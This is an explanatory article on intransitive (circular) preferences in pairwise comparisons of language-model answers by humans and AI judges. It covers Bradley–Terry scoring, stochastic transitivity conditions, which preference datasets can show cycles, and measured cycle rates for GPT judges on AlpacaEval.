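# Intransitive preferences in human and AI-judge comparisons of language-model answers: how often they occur and what causes them

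## Pairwise comparisons, single scores and what transitivity requires

Preferences are intransitive when someone prefers A to B and B to C, yet prefers C to A. Psychologists and economists have tested since the 1950s how far human choices follow a consistent order. The question now matters in practice for language models, the systems behind chatbots, because developers train and rank them using comparisons in which a judge reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The judge can be a paid labeller, a member of the public, or a second language model, called an AI judge.

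Developers turn thousands or millions of such judgments into scores, one for each answer or model. If A's score is above B's and B's is above C's, then A's is above C's, whichever one judges chose when they compared A with C directly. Anyone who reports a single score therefore assumes that preferences do not form cycles, and the usual way of computing scores assumes much more.

### How comparisons become scores

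A reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, which should be higher for answers that people like better. It is used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method for making a raw language model follow people's wishes. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) divides RLHF into three stages. Developers first fine-tune the language model on good demonstrations, then train the reward model on people's comparisons of pairs of answers, and finally adjust the language model so that its answers earn high reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

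The labellers supply choices and the reward is a number, so the method needs a rule that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a score s and sets the chance of preferring A to B at

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s_B − s_A)).

Equivalently, the logarithm of the odds (the chance of choosing A divided by the chance of choosing B) equals s_A − s_B. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being chosen, while a gap of one gives the higher-scored answer a 73% chance and a gap of two gives it 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to every score doesn't change the probabilities. To train a reward model, the developer runs both answers through the network to get their scores, then uses the formula to compute the probability of the choice the labeller made. Training adjusts the network's weights to raise that probability over the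 whole set of pairs.

Some newer methods drop the separate reward model but still assume that each answer has a single score. In direct preference optimization (DPO), Raheja and Pochhi explain, the developer trains the language model directly on the pairs. An answer's score is then proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of the tuned model's probability for that answer to the original model's. DPO still feeds these scores through the Bradley–Terry formula.

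Chatbot leaderboards use the same formula to rank models. On Arena (earlier LMArena), the best-known of them, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. According to Arena's *FAQ*, these votes set the rankings through a Bradley–Terry rating, and only votes cast before the site reveals the models' names count. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) describes how the platform gives each model one score, choosing the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. The platform weights each vote by the inverse of the chance of drawing that pair of models, so that pairs shown often do not dominate. LMArena's public software package, *Arena Rank*, fits the Bradley–Terry model to the site's votes. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model needs at least 1,000 votes before it appears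 on the leaderboard.

A single score per model is attractive because it replaces a very large table of pairwise probabilities. According to Mehr News' *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی* (2026), Arena's text leaderboard of August 21, 2026 was based on more than 7.9 million votes over 394 models. That many models make 77,421 possible pairs, each with its own probability, and Bradley–Terry reduces them to 394 numbers. It also gives predictions for pairs that seldom or never met, since it can calculate a probability from any two scores. The gaps at the top are small. In the last week of November 2026, the leading model had 1527 points and the one in 22nd place had 1488, as IT之家 reported in *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). If Arena's points follow the usual Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one, the leader would win about 56% of votes between those two.

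### Whose probability, and between what

The choice probability P(A over B) is the chance that a given chooser or population prefers A to B. For one person or AI judge, it is the share of times they would pick A if they faced the same pair repeatedly without remembering earlier rounds. For a population, it is the chance that a randomly drawn member picks A. A population figure of 60% can come from people who each pick A six times in ten, or from 60% who always pick A and 40% who never do, and a table of choice probabilities looks the same in both cases. P(A over B) and P(B over A) always add to one.

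Estimating a choice probability requires repeated verdicts on the same pair, because each comparison gives only one verdict. The standard statistical approach, as in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026), is to model the verdicts on a pair as independent flips of the same weighted coin.

It also matters whether the alternatives are answers or models. At the answer level, where reward models work, people or AI judges compare specific answers to one prompt. At the model level, they compare whole models, and the votes pool many prompts, users and answers from each model. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, define the model-level probability as an average of answer-level choice probabilities. For each prompt, they average over every pair of answers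 the two models might produce, weighted by how likely each pair is, and then they average over prompts. Because of this averaging, model-level probabilities can violate a transitivity condition that all the answer-level probabilities satisfy.

### The conditions, from weakest to strongest

When choices vary, transitivity has to be restated in terms of probabilities, which can be done in several ways. The mildest version is weak stochastic transitivity: if P(A over B) and P(B over C) are both at least 0.5, then P(A over C) is at least 0.5. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026), a paper on random choice, notes that this is ordinary transitivity applied to the relation "wins at least half the time". The condition restricts which option has the majority but not how large that majority is.

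Under the same premise, strong stochastic transitivity requires P(A over C) to be at least as large as the larger of P(A over B) and P(B over C). Put another way, when the answers are ranked from best to worst, a higher-ranked answer does at least as well as a lower-ranked one against every opponent. *To stay discovered* (2018), a paper on the mathematics of tournaments, proves that the two versions are equivalent.

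The Bradley–Terry model imposes the score-difference rule. It sets the log-odds that one answer beats another equal to the difference between their scores, so log-odds must add along a chain, because (s_A − s_B) + (s_B − s_C) = s_A − s_C. The log-odds for A against B and B against C therefore determine the log-odds for A against C.

Suppose that P(A over B) and P(B over C) are both 0.6. Weak stochastic transitivity then allows any value of P(A over C) from 0.5 to 1, and strong stochastic transitivity allows any value from 0.6 to 1. The score-difference rule allows only one value. It multiplies the odds of 1.5 for each step to get 2.25, which gives P(A over C) = 2.25 / 3.25 = 0.692. The table adds a second case with unequal steps. It also includes moderate stochastic transitivity, an intermediate condition that requires P(A over C) to be at least the smaller of the two rates.

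| Condition | P(A over C) when both steps are 0.6 | P(A over C) when the steps are 0.6 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | at least 0.5 | at least 0.5 |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | at least 0.6 | at least 0.6 |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | at least 0.6 | at least 0.8 |
| Score-difference rule | exactly 0.692 | exactly 0.857 |

Each condition implies the weaker ones. If a chooser obeys the score-difference rule and prefers A to B and B to C at least half the time, both log-odds are zero or positive. Their sum, which is the log-odds of A over C, is therefore at least as large as either one. So P(A over C) is at least the larger of the two rates, as the strong condition requires. Both rates are at least 0.5, so P(A over C) is too, which satisfies the weak condition.

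The weaker conditions do not imply the stronger ones. If P(A over B) and P(B over C) are both 0.6, a value of 0.55 for P(A over C) satisfies the weak condition but fails the strong one. Values of 0.65 and 0.9 both satisfy the strong condition but break the score-difference rule. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) describes the full nesting, from Bradley–Terry, the most restrictive, to no restriction at all.

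The Thurstone model, which replaces Bradley–Terry's logistic curve with the normal one, would put P(A over C) at 0.694 in the example, so switching to it hardly helps explain the 0.65. Some rising curve will always fit a single triple (three answers compared in all three pairs) that meets the strong condition, but this is not always true with four items. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, give an example with cars where no such curve fits. Cars 1 to 4 run 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres per litre, and their comfort falls in the same order. A buyer always takes the more economical car if it is ahead by at least 10 kilometres per litre, and otherwise chooses by comfort, with some randomness. The resulting probabilities are 6/8 for car 1 over car 2, 5/8 for car 3 over car 4, 7/8 for car 1 over car 3, and 1 for car 2 over car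 4.

No set of scores can produce these probabilities, whatever curve converts score gaps into probabilities. Car 1 beats car 2 with probability 6/8 and car 3 beats car 4 with probability 5/8, so the score gap between cars 1 and 2 must be larger than the gap between cars 3 and 4. Adding the gap between cars 2 and 3 to both shows that the gap between cars 1 and 3 must be larger than the gap between cars 2 and 4. But car 1 is less likely to beat car 3 than car 2 is to beat car 4. The buyer's choices are neither circular nor odd, but they depend on two things, and one score per car cannot represent both.

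Disagreement between people has a similar effect. Haghtalab and colleagues imagine six models, a to f, which 60% of users rank in alphabetical order and 40% in exactly the reverse order. Each model then beats every later one with probability 0.6, however far apart they are in the list. For any three models, all three pairwise probabilities are therefore 0.6, which is the minimum the strong condition allows but below the 0.692 the score-difference rule requires. Bradley–Terry scores fitted to equal numbers of votes on each pair in such a triple predict about 57%, 57% and 63%, when the true figure is 60% for every pair. These errors are small and would take many votes to detect. The ranking built on the scores can still serve people badly, because its top three models are a, b and c, which 40% of users rank as the bottom three.

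Pooling over prompts can push in the opposite direction. Suppose that on half of the prompts people choose model A over model B 90% of the time and split evenly between B and C, while on the other half they split evenly between A and B and choose B over C 90% of the time. If the score-difference rule holds exactly within each half, people choose A over C 90% of the time in both. Pooled over all prompts, they choose A over B 70% of the time, B over C 70% of the time and A over C 90% of the time, but applying the rule to the first two pooled rates would give 84.5% for A over C. A failure of the rule on a leaderboard therefore doesn't prove that it fails for any particular prompt.

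Shah and colleagues prove that the strong condition is almost as useful as a score model for estimating the whole table of probabilities from limited data. The weak and moderate conditions are nearly useless for this, since the worst-case error is about as large as with no assumption. Shah and colleagues also cite choice experiments, none on language models, in which score models fit poorly. They quote one of these, by Ballinger and colleagues, which concludes that the strong condition "usually survives scrutiny". If votes on chatbot answers behave like those choices, the score-difference rule should fail most often, and violations of the weak condition should be much rarer.

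### Cycles in the record and cycles in the probabilities

The word "cycle" has two meanings in this literature. In the narrow sense, a cycle occurs in recorded judgments when someone compares A, B and C in all three pairs and prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a review of the statistics, uses the older name, circular triad. A majority cycle, known as a Condorcet cycle in voting theory, occurs in choice probabilities when P(A over B), P(B over C) and P(C over A) are all above 0.5.

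Chance can produce a cycle in the recorded verdicts even when the majority preferences contain none. Suppose a judge follows Bradley–Terry exactly, with the rates 0.6, 0.6 and 0.692 from the example, and gives one independent verdict on each pair. The judge will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.308, or about 11%. The opposite cycle has probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.692, which is also about 11%. About 22% of such triples are therefore circular, slightly below the 25% expected if each verdict were a fair coin flip. The two directions being equally likely is equivalent to the score-difference rule, so a judge who is more likely to produce one cycle than the other violates that rule.

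Majority preferences can also form a cycle when no individual's preferences do. Liu and colleagues give the classic example, the Condorcet paradox. One third of the population ranks three answers A, B, C; another third ranks them B, C, A; the last third ranks them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Any one of these people would give consistent verdicts on all three pairs, but if a different, randomly drawn person judged each pair, the verdicts would form a cycle one time in three. How to interpret a recorded cycle therefore depends on who gave the three verdicts and how many times they gave them.

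Differences between prompts can produce a majority cycle, just as differences between voters can. Suppose everyone ranks three models A, B, C on coding, B, C, A on essays, and C, A, B on arithmetic. If users ask for the three kinds of help equally often, the leaderboard has a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two thirds of the time, although no reader has circular preferences among the three answers to any prompt. Conversely, two prompts whose majority cycles run in opposite directions can cancel, leaving every pair of models at 50% overall.

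If no pair of answers is tied at exactly 0.5, a triple violates weak stochastic transitivity if and only if it forms a majority cycle. Liu and colleagues prove that any set of answers with a majority cycle contains one of length three, so checking triples is enough to find out whether there are any cycles.

A scalar reward cannot represent a majority cycle. Matching all three majorities would require s_A > s_B, s_B > s_C and s_C > s_A, which is impossible, so the reward must get at least one pair wrong. Liu and colleagues also prove the converse, that if a set of answers has no ties and no majority cycle, some assignment of one reward per answer agrees with every majority. Their result does not depend on the Bradley–Terry curve, because it requires only that the answer preferred by the majority have the higher reward. In the symmetrical Condorcet case, with equal numbers of votes on each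 pair, Bradley–Terry gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% where the true figure is 67%. The errors can be worse when the cycle is lopsided. For example, suppose P(A over B) is 0.9, P(B over C) is 0.6 and P(C over A) is 0.55. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, Bradley–Terry ranks answers by their total share of wins, which is 1.35 for A, 0.95 for C and 0.70 for B. The resulting order A, C, B contradicts the majority on two of the three pairs, while the order A, B, C contradicts it on only one.

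## Which preference datasets can show a cycle

Most public preference datasets cannot show a cycle, even if the people or AI judges who labeled them have intransitive preferences. A cycle needs three answers to the same prompt and a separate judgment of each of the three pairs. If only two pairs are judged, some ranking always fits the results. Software can fill in the third result from a ranking or from scores, but that result is automatically consistent with the other two.

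A dataset can show a cycle in one person's preferences only if that person judged all three pairs among the same three answers. It can show a majority cycle only if each pair was judged more than once.

Such data are expensive. Four answers make six pairs and seven make 21, and a developer who pays for 21 verdicts will usually learn more if each is on a different prompt. Researchers can also save money by assuming transitivity. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (Amidei, 2020) describes annotation software that skips the pair A and C once an annotator has preferred A to B and B to C, and fills in the missing verdict, so the resulting dataset has no cycles by design.

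### What the common corpora record

The table covers nine corpora of preference data and lists which of them could show a cycle among answers or among models.

| Corpus | Answers per prompt | What it records | Labels per item | Answer-level cycle possible? | Model-level cycle possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | 2 | a person's choice | 1 | no | no, models not named |
| OpenAI summarize-from-feedback | 2 per comparison, but posts recur | a person's choice | varies | only for posts where all three pairs occur | yes |
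| UltraFeedback | 4 | AI ratings on four criteria | 1 per criterion | no | yes |
| Nectar | 7 | an AI ranking | 1 | no | yes |
| HelpSteer2 | 2 | human ratings on five qualities | 3 or more | no | no, models not named |
| MultiPref | 2 per comparison | people's choices | 4 | not by design | yes |
| PRISM | up to 4 | one person's ratings | 1 | no | yes |
| Chatbot Arena releases | 2 | one visitor's vote | 1 | no | yes |
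| LFQA-HP-1M | about 4 pairs per question | mostly preferences inferred from forum scores | 1 | not in the forum part | only in the Arena part |

HH-RLHF has the most common design, in which a crowdworker chats with a model, receives two replies and picks one. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) lists 338,704 conversations from 143 users in the corpus. Each comparison supplies two of these conversations, one ending in the chosen reply and one in the rejected reply, so the corpus holds about 169,000 comparisons. Each comparison has its own conversation history and only two replies, so it lacks the third answer that a cycle requires.

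In MultiPref, four people judge each pair, so their split gives a rough choice probability, which HH-RLHF cannot provide. The dataset still compares one pair at a time, so it shows how often people disagree, but not whether the majority preferences form a cycle.

Summarize-from-feedback is a better dataset for finding cycles. It contains people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts and identifies the worker who made each choice. The same post often recurs with other summaries, so some posts may have choices for all three pairs among three summaries, possibly from the same person. Counting cycles would first require finding those posts.

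### Ratings, rankings and forum scores

Any preference pairs that a developer extracts from one rater's ratings or rankings of the answers to a prompt are transitive, so they cannot form a cycle. If a rater gives A a 4, B a 3 and C a 2, then A is above C, even if the rater never compared the two side by side and would have picked C. A ranking likewise puts the first-place answer above the third-place answer.

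Training files store pairs derived from ratings or rankings in the same form as real choices, with a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, so the two are hard to tell apart. Four rated answers yield up to six such pairs, and a ranking of seven yields 21. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gathered 40 million public pairs in this form from more than 40 sources. If many of those pairs come from ratings, the collection will contain few cycles for that reason alone.

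The Skywork team removes further evidence of cycles when it cleans its data. It discards exact duplicates, meaning rows with the same conversation, chosen answer and rejected answer. If three people preferred A and one preferred B, only one row for each side would remain, and the data would no longer show which answer the majority preferred. A later filter keeps a pair only if its label agrees with a reward model that the team trained on human-verified choices. No complete cycle can pass this filter, because the model gives each answer a single score, and such scores always contradict at least one label in a cycle.

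Several people's ratings of the same answers can reveal a majority cycle if the corpus keeps each person's ratings separate. If three people ranked three answers at random, their majorities would form a cycle in 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or 5.6% of the time. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark built on long AI-written research reports, labels each task with a single agreed ranking. Three annotators with PhD-level training first ranked the reports independently, then discussed any differences to reach agreement, and the benchmark dropped cases where they could not agree. Any majority cycle in the independent rankings would therefore be missing from the labels, because a single ranking cannot contain one.

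PRISM does not allow even this for answers, since only the person who starts a conversation rates its answers. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compares how the same annotator scored similar prompts, in PRISM and in a second dataset, and finds that the typical annotator is routinely inconsistent. Those conflicts are between prompts, so they are not cycles among the answers to one prompt.

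Cycles become possible again when a researcher pools wins over prompts. For each pair of models in PRISM or UltraFeedback, the researcher can calculate the share of prompts on which one model's answer has the higher rating. These shares can form a majority cycle, as in the earlier example of models that are good at coding, essays and arithmetic. No cycle can appear if the researcher instead averages all the ratings into one mean per model.

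Most of the questions in *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) cannot show a cycle, despite the dataset's size. It contains 1.3 million human preferences over answers to 300,000 questions that call for a long explanation, or more than four pairs per question on average. But most of the questions come from SHP-2, a collection of Reddit and Stack Exchange posts in which no reader compared two answers directly. In SHP-2, comment A counts as preferred to comment B if A appeared later and still has the higher score. If A is later and higher-scoring than B, and B is later and higher-scoring than C, then A is later and higher-scoring than C, so the rule cannot produce a cycle, however many answers a question has.

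The other two sources for LFQA-HP-1M contain direct human choices but are much smaller. One is a set of about 17,000 long-form questions, and the other is an early Chatbot Arena release of 33,000 conversations. Jahan and colleagues report cycle rates for three AI judges but not for the human labels.

If a corpus has at least three answers per prompt, researchers can collect new verdicts on every pair of those answers. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) did this with AI judges on UltraFeedback. Cycles found this way come from the new judge's verdicts, so they are not evidence about the corpus's original labels.

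### Why Arena votes test only models

Chiang and colleagues describe 243,329 Arena conversations from 90,051 users up to January 2024. Each vote compares two answers to one prompt. Some prompts recur, but the models generate new answers each time, so two votes on the same prompt rarely concern the same two answers. The data would include votes on all three pairs among three answers only by chance.

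When votes are grouped by model, it is easy to find triples with votes on all three pairs. Fifty models make 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples. If the 243,329 votes were spread evenly, each pair would have about 199, giving a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way on its choice probability. The actual spread is uneven because the platform deliberately shows pairs of similar strength more often. This helps a search for majority cycles, which are most likely among models of similar strength, but it leaves lopsided pairs with fewer votes.

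Chiang and colleagues also had two experts relabel 160 of the comparisons, without knowing which models had written the answers. The crowd's votes matched an expert's between 73% and 83% of the time, while the experts matched each other 90% of the time on one pair of models and 79% on the other. These repeated labels help estimate noise, but they can't be used to test transitivity, even at the model level. Every relabelled comparison was between GPT-4-Turbo and either Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo, so the sample has no comparisons between the latter two.

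### Human cycle counts

Nobody appears to have published a count of cycles in human verdicts on specific language-model answers, for these nine corpora or any other. The closest evidence comes from research on search engines, where judges see two documents and say which is more relevant to a query. *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* (2021) reports that earlier work found trained judges' verdicts to be transitive, so researchers could collect far fewer verdicts.

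In the 2021 paper, first presented at a conference in 2017, Hui and Berberich tested whether the same holds for crowdworkers. They used queries and documents from the TREC Web Track, a public test collection for search engines, and pooled several workers' judgments on each pair. When the workers preferred document A to B and B to C, they also preferred A to C at least 96% of the time.

That leaves at most 4% for cycles. The chance rate to compare this with depends on whether the 4% is a share of all triples or of chains in which A beat B and B beat C. Coin flips would produce cycles in 25% of triples and 50% of chains. The rate for chains is higher because a cycle contains three such chains and an ordered triple contains only one. For the same reason, if 4% of chains ended in a cycle, only 1.4% of triples would be circular. Either way, the crowd was far more consistent than chance.

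The figure may not apply to chatbot answers. A search collection includes plainly irrelevant documents, which makes many verdicts easy, whereas two competent answers from good models can be very close in quality. Pooling verdicts also removes much of the noise in individual ones and can hide cycles in one person's choices.

Ties gave a very different result. When the workers could call two documents equally relevant, and tied A with B and B with C, they tied A with C only 32% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from picking at random among the three options. This is a failure of transitivity but not a cycle, and a single score per document can explain it. If A is slightly better than B and B slightly better than C, a judge may miss both small gaps but notice the larger one between A and C.

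The difference between cycles and other failures also matters for Amidei's proposal, which uses transitivity to measure how consistent one annotator is. The usual method shows an annotator the same items again later. Amidei would instead have each annotator judge all three pairs in a number of triples, and would compare the share of transitive triples with the share expected by chance:

consistency = (observed share − chance share) / (1 − chance share).

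If the annotator may declare ties, 13 of the 27 possible patterns of verdicts on a triple are transitive, so the chance share is 0.48. Without ties, six of the eight patterns are transitive and the chance share is 0.75, which Amidei considers too high for the measure to be suitable. The recommended version therefore allows ties. Only two of its 14 intransitive patterns are cycles, and the other twelve include at least one tie, so an annotator could score poorly without ever producing a cycle.

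Amidei had not yet applied the method to human judgments. The paper illustrates the formula with verdicts from three imaginary annotators, one of whom is transitive on two triples out of three and scores 0.34. The evidence on human cycles at this level therefore comes only from the search-engine studies, which concern documents rather than model answers.

In experiments reported in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), annotators failed to notice when researchers had swapped their recorded preferences. The paper recommends replacing single labels with more robust methods, including tournaments among answers with consistency checks. Such tournaments would contain closed triples if every answer were compared with every other.

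### The cycles assembled from UltraFeedback

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) assembled a dataset that consists entirely of cycles. They used it to test the General Preference Model, a reward model that can represent circular preferences, which they propose in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*. They took UltraFeedback prompts with at least three answers and with ratings for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness, then searched for triples of answers whose ratings form a cycle if the criterion changes from pair to pair.

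In Zhang and colleagues' example, A has a higher honesty rating than B, B has a higher helpfulness rating than C, and C has a higher honesty rating than A. They record this as a preference for A over B, B over C and C over A. They made four subsets, each leaving out one of the four criteria and containing 216 to 363 items.

The cycle comes only from judging two pairs on honesty and the remaining pair on helpfulness. The honesty ratings rank the answers C, A, B, while the helpfulness ratings put B above C. A labeller who applied either criterion to all three pairs, or added the two ratings together, would be consistent.

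Cycles of this kind are easy to build. With two criteria and no ties, three answers can form one whenever the worst answer on one criterion beats the best answer on that criterion when the two are compared on the other. If the criteria are unrelated, this is true of half of all triples. Zhang and colleagues kept only the triples that formed a cycle, so the size of their dataset doesn't show how common cycles are.

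The dataset also contains no human choices, because UltraFeedback's ratings come from GPT-4. Chiang and colleagues classify UltraFeedback as a synthetic approximation of human preferences. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless describe their model's accuracy on the cycles as the percentage of human preferences it predicts correctly. The near-perfect score shows that the model can represent a cycle, but it doesn't show that human annotators produce cycles.

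The construction would be relevant to real preferences if annotators who gave an overall verdict judged one pair mainly on honesty and the next mainly on helpfulness, which is plausible. Amidei warns that annotators may use different aspects for different pairs when a criterion is as vague as "overall quality", and that the resulting intransitivity is not strictly a failure of consistency. But UltraFeedback contains no comparisons that could show whether annotators do this.

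Zhang and colleagues also offer two examples meant to show that cycles can occur even when the criteria stay the same. In one, the prompt asks for the history of the Mississippi Arts Center in Jackson. They argue that answer A beats B because it is more accurate, that some evaluators prefer B to C because C describes a different institution, and that others prefer C to A because C is more thorough. No votes were recorded. These are guesses about different people, who might each have a consistent ranking. Summed over the four criteria, the example's ratings are 17 for C, 14 for A and 13 for B, which gives a ranking with no cycle.

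The other example is about a school cooking competition, and the proposed cycle is again A over B, B over C and C over A. The ratings add up to 18 each for B and C, and 16 for A. B scores higher than A on three of the four criteria, although the cycle requires people to prefer A over B.

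## How often AI judges choose in a circle

Researchers have studied cycles in AI judges far more often than in people, because a language model can judge every pair in a set of answers without the need to recruit annotators. The published figures run from 0.25% to more than 80%. Much of that spread comes from teams counting different things, and all of the figures are hard to interpret without knowing how many cycles a judge would produce by chance.

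### What chance produces

Suppose a judge gives one verdict on each of the three pairs and the verdicts are independent. A cycle can run in either direction, so its probability is the sum of two products:

P(cycle) = P(A over B) × P(B over C) × P(C over A) + P(B over A) × P(C over B) × P(A over C).

If the judge flips a coin each time, each of the two possible cycles has a probability of 1/8, so the chance of a cycle is 25%. A Bradley–Terry judge who prefers A to B and B to C 60% of the time has a 22% chance of a cycle, as computed earlier. If both preferences are 90%, P(A over C) is 98.8% under the score-difference rule, and the chance of a cycle falls to 2%. The chance of a cycle therefore depends heavily on how close the answers are in quality, even for a judge who has a fixed score for every answer.

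Strong stochastic transitivity caps the chance at 25%. Write p for P(A over B), q for P(B over C) and r for P(A over C), with p and q both at least 0.5. The chance of a cycle is then

pq(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − q)r.

Increasing r never raises the chance of a circle, because the chance changes by 1 − p − q times the increase, and p + q is at least 1. The chance is therefore highest when r is as low as the condition allows. Strong stochastic transitivity requires r to be at least the larger of p and q. If p is the larger, setting r = p gives a chance of p(1 − p), which is at most 25%, and only 9% when p is 0.9. Moderate stochastic transitivity lets r fall to the smaller rate, q, which gives q(1 − q), also at most 25%.

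The weak condition allows more cycles. If A always beats B, B always beats C, and A beats C half the time, then comparing each pair once produces a cycle half the time, even though the majority preferences don't form one.

The chance can also be written as 25% + xy + yz + zx, where x, y and z are the amounts by which P(A over B), P(B over C) and P(C over A) exceed one half. In a majority cycle all three are positive, so the chance of recording a cycle is always above 25%. In the Condorcet example, where each majority is two thirds, it is 33%. A rate above 25% on one triple, measured over many independent attempts, is therefore evidence against the strong and moderate conditions. A rate of 5% averaged over thousands of triples is much less informative, because the average could include a few true majority cycles among many easy triples.

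The formula assumes that verdicts vary when the judge sees the same pair again. Researchers often run AI judges at temperature zero, where a model gives its most probable output, so the verdicts hardly vary. The 25% benchmark still works as the rate to expect across many triples if the verdicts were unrelated to any ranking.

### Counting circular triads

The statisticians Kendall and Babington Smith devised the standard method for counting cycles of three, or circular triads, in 1940. If three answers are not in a cycle, exactly one of them beat the other two. The number of circular triads is therefore the total number of triples minus the number of pairs that each answer beat, summed over all answers. For example, suppose four answers have 3, 1, 1 and 1 wins. The first beat both answers in three pairs and the others did so in none, so one of the four triples is circular, the one made up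 of the three answers that lost to the first.

When there are more than three answers, not every triple can be circular. At most 14 of the 35 triples can be circular for seven answers, and 20 of the 56 for eight. Kendall and Babington Smith's coefficient of consistency is one minus the ratio of observed circular triples to this maximum, so it is 0 when the verdicts are as circular as possible and 1 when no triple is circular.

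*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) used the coefficient to test judges that might one day set priorities for scarce services. Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models decided which of two households should get housing help first, or which of two emergency patients a nurse should see first. Llama had the highest coefficient on these datasets. Qwen did best on a different measure, agreement between rankings from separate runs, and DeepSeek often came between the two.

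A low cycle rate does not guarantee that a second run would give the same order. A judge that drew a new random ranking for each run and followed it would never produce a cycle, but its rankings would change from run to run. Conversely, a judge with a fixed set of circular preferences would make the same choices in every run.

Pokharel and colleagues also work out how the coefficient depends on the number of items. For a large set, it is roughly one minus four times the share of triples that are circular, so a judge with 5% circular triples scores about 0.8 and one choosing at random scores about 0. With only eight items, the share is multiplied by 2.8 instead of four, and a random judge scores 0.3 on average. The share of circular triples is easier to compare between studies because its chance value is 25% whatever the number of items. On the housing and hospital data, the coefficient levelled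 off as they added cases, so the share of circular triples stayed about the same. The coefficient kept rising in tournaments they simulated from Bradley–Terry scores.

A researcher can estimate the share of triples that form cycles without judging every pair. If each pair has a 50% chance of selection, about one triple in eight will have all three verdicts, and the share of cycles among those triples is an unbiased estimate of the overall share.

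### Two GPT judges on AlpacaEval

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, made the most detailed measurement. They used AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 prompts that ranks chatbots by how often a judge prefers their answers to those of one fixed baseline, GPT-4-Turbo. This method assumes transitivity because it doesn't compare the ranked models directly with each other. The team had GPT-4-Turbo judge every pair among 20 models, using their stored answers. They also chose four triples of models, some far apart in quality and some close, and compared GPT-4-Turbo's judgments on them with those of GPT-3.5-Turbo.

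The judge picks the better answer by outputting a one-character label. Xu and colleagues recorded the probability it gave each of the two labels to measure how strongly it favored one answer. They queried each pair twice in each order and averaged the results. An average above 0.525 counted as a win, one below 0.475 as a loss, and anything between as a tie.

Their first metric is the percentage of prompts on which the three results are intransitive. The table shows this percentage with the tie band, as in their main results, and without it, as in their appendix.

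| Models whose answers the judge compared | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, no ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, no ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| Yi-34B, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

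GPT-3.5-Turbo's failure rate of 21% to 23% is below the 52% expected from a judge that chooses at random among win, loss and tie. Its closeness to the 25% expected from a coin-flipping judge is accidental, because a coin-flipping judge never declares a tie. As with Amidei's measure, most of the patterns that break transitivity when ties are allowed are not cycles. Most of the failures that the first metric counts involve ties, as in the earlier study of search documents.

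Without the tie band, only true cycles remain. Over the four triples, GPT-4-Turbo produced them in 43 of 3,220 cases and GPT-3.5-Turbo in 42. The paper's conclusion that the weaker judge is less transitive therefore depends on ties and on the paper's second metric.

GPT-3.5-Turbo has so many ties because it chooses largely by position. On more than 96% of prompts, reversing the order of the answers flipped at least one of its three preferences. Averaging over both orders cancels most of this effect and leaves values close to 0.5, which the band turns into ties. Without the band, even a value of 0.501 counts as a win, and these tiny leads are consistent with one another. Xu and colleagues suggest that other fixed biases produce them. A judge that slightly favoured longer answers, for example, would never choose in a circle.

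Averaging also explains why the strict figures are so far below the chance values above. A Bradley–Terry judge with two 60% preferences produces cycles 22% of the time when it judges each pair once, but never when a researcher takes its exact probabilities and counts the answer above 0.5 as preferred. Such figures are closer to a count of majority cycles within one judge than to a count of cycles in recorded verdicts.

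The second metric measures how far a judge's choices depart from the score-difference rule. For each pair in a triple, it calculates the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the observed probability and the one the rule implies from the other two pairs. This divergence is zero when two probability distributions match and grows as they differ. On every triple judged, the average over the three pairs is 0.11 to 0.14 for GPT-4-Turbo and about 0.26 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. The printed formula for the implied probability gives B's chance of beating A instead of A's chance of beating B. This is probably a typo, but it is a reason to rely on the comparison between the judges more than on the values themselves.

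For GPT-4-Turbo, both metrics are highest when the three models are close in quality, as expected from the chance formula. The table shows this for four triples, and Xu and colleagues find the same pattern when they plot every ordered triple of the 20 models against the gaps in their AlpacaEval win rates. GPT-3.5-Turbo's figures hardly change from one triple to the next.

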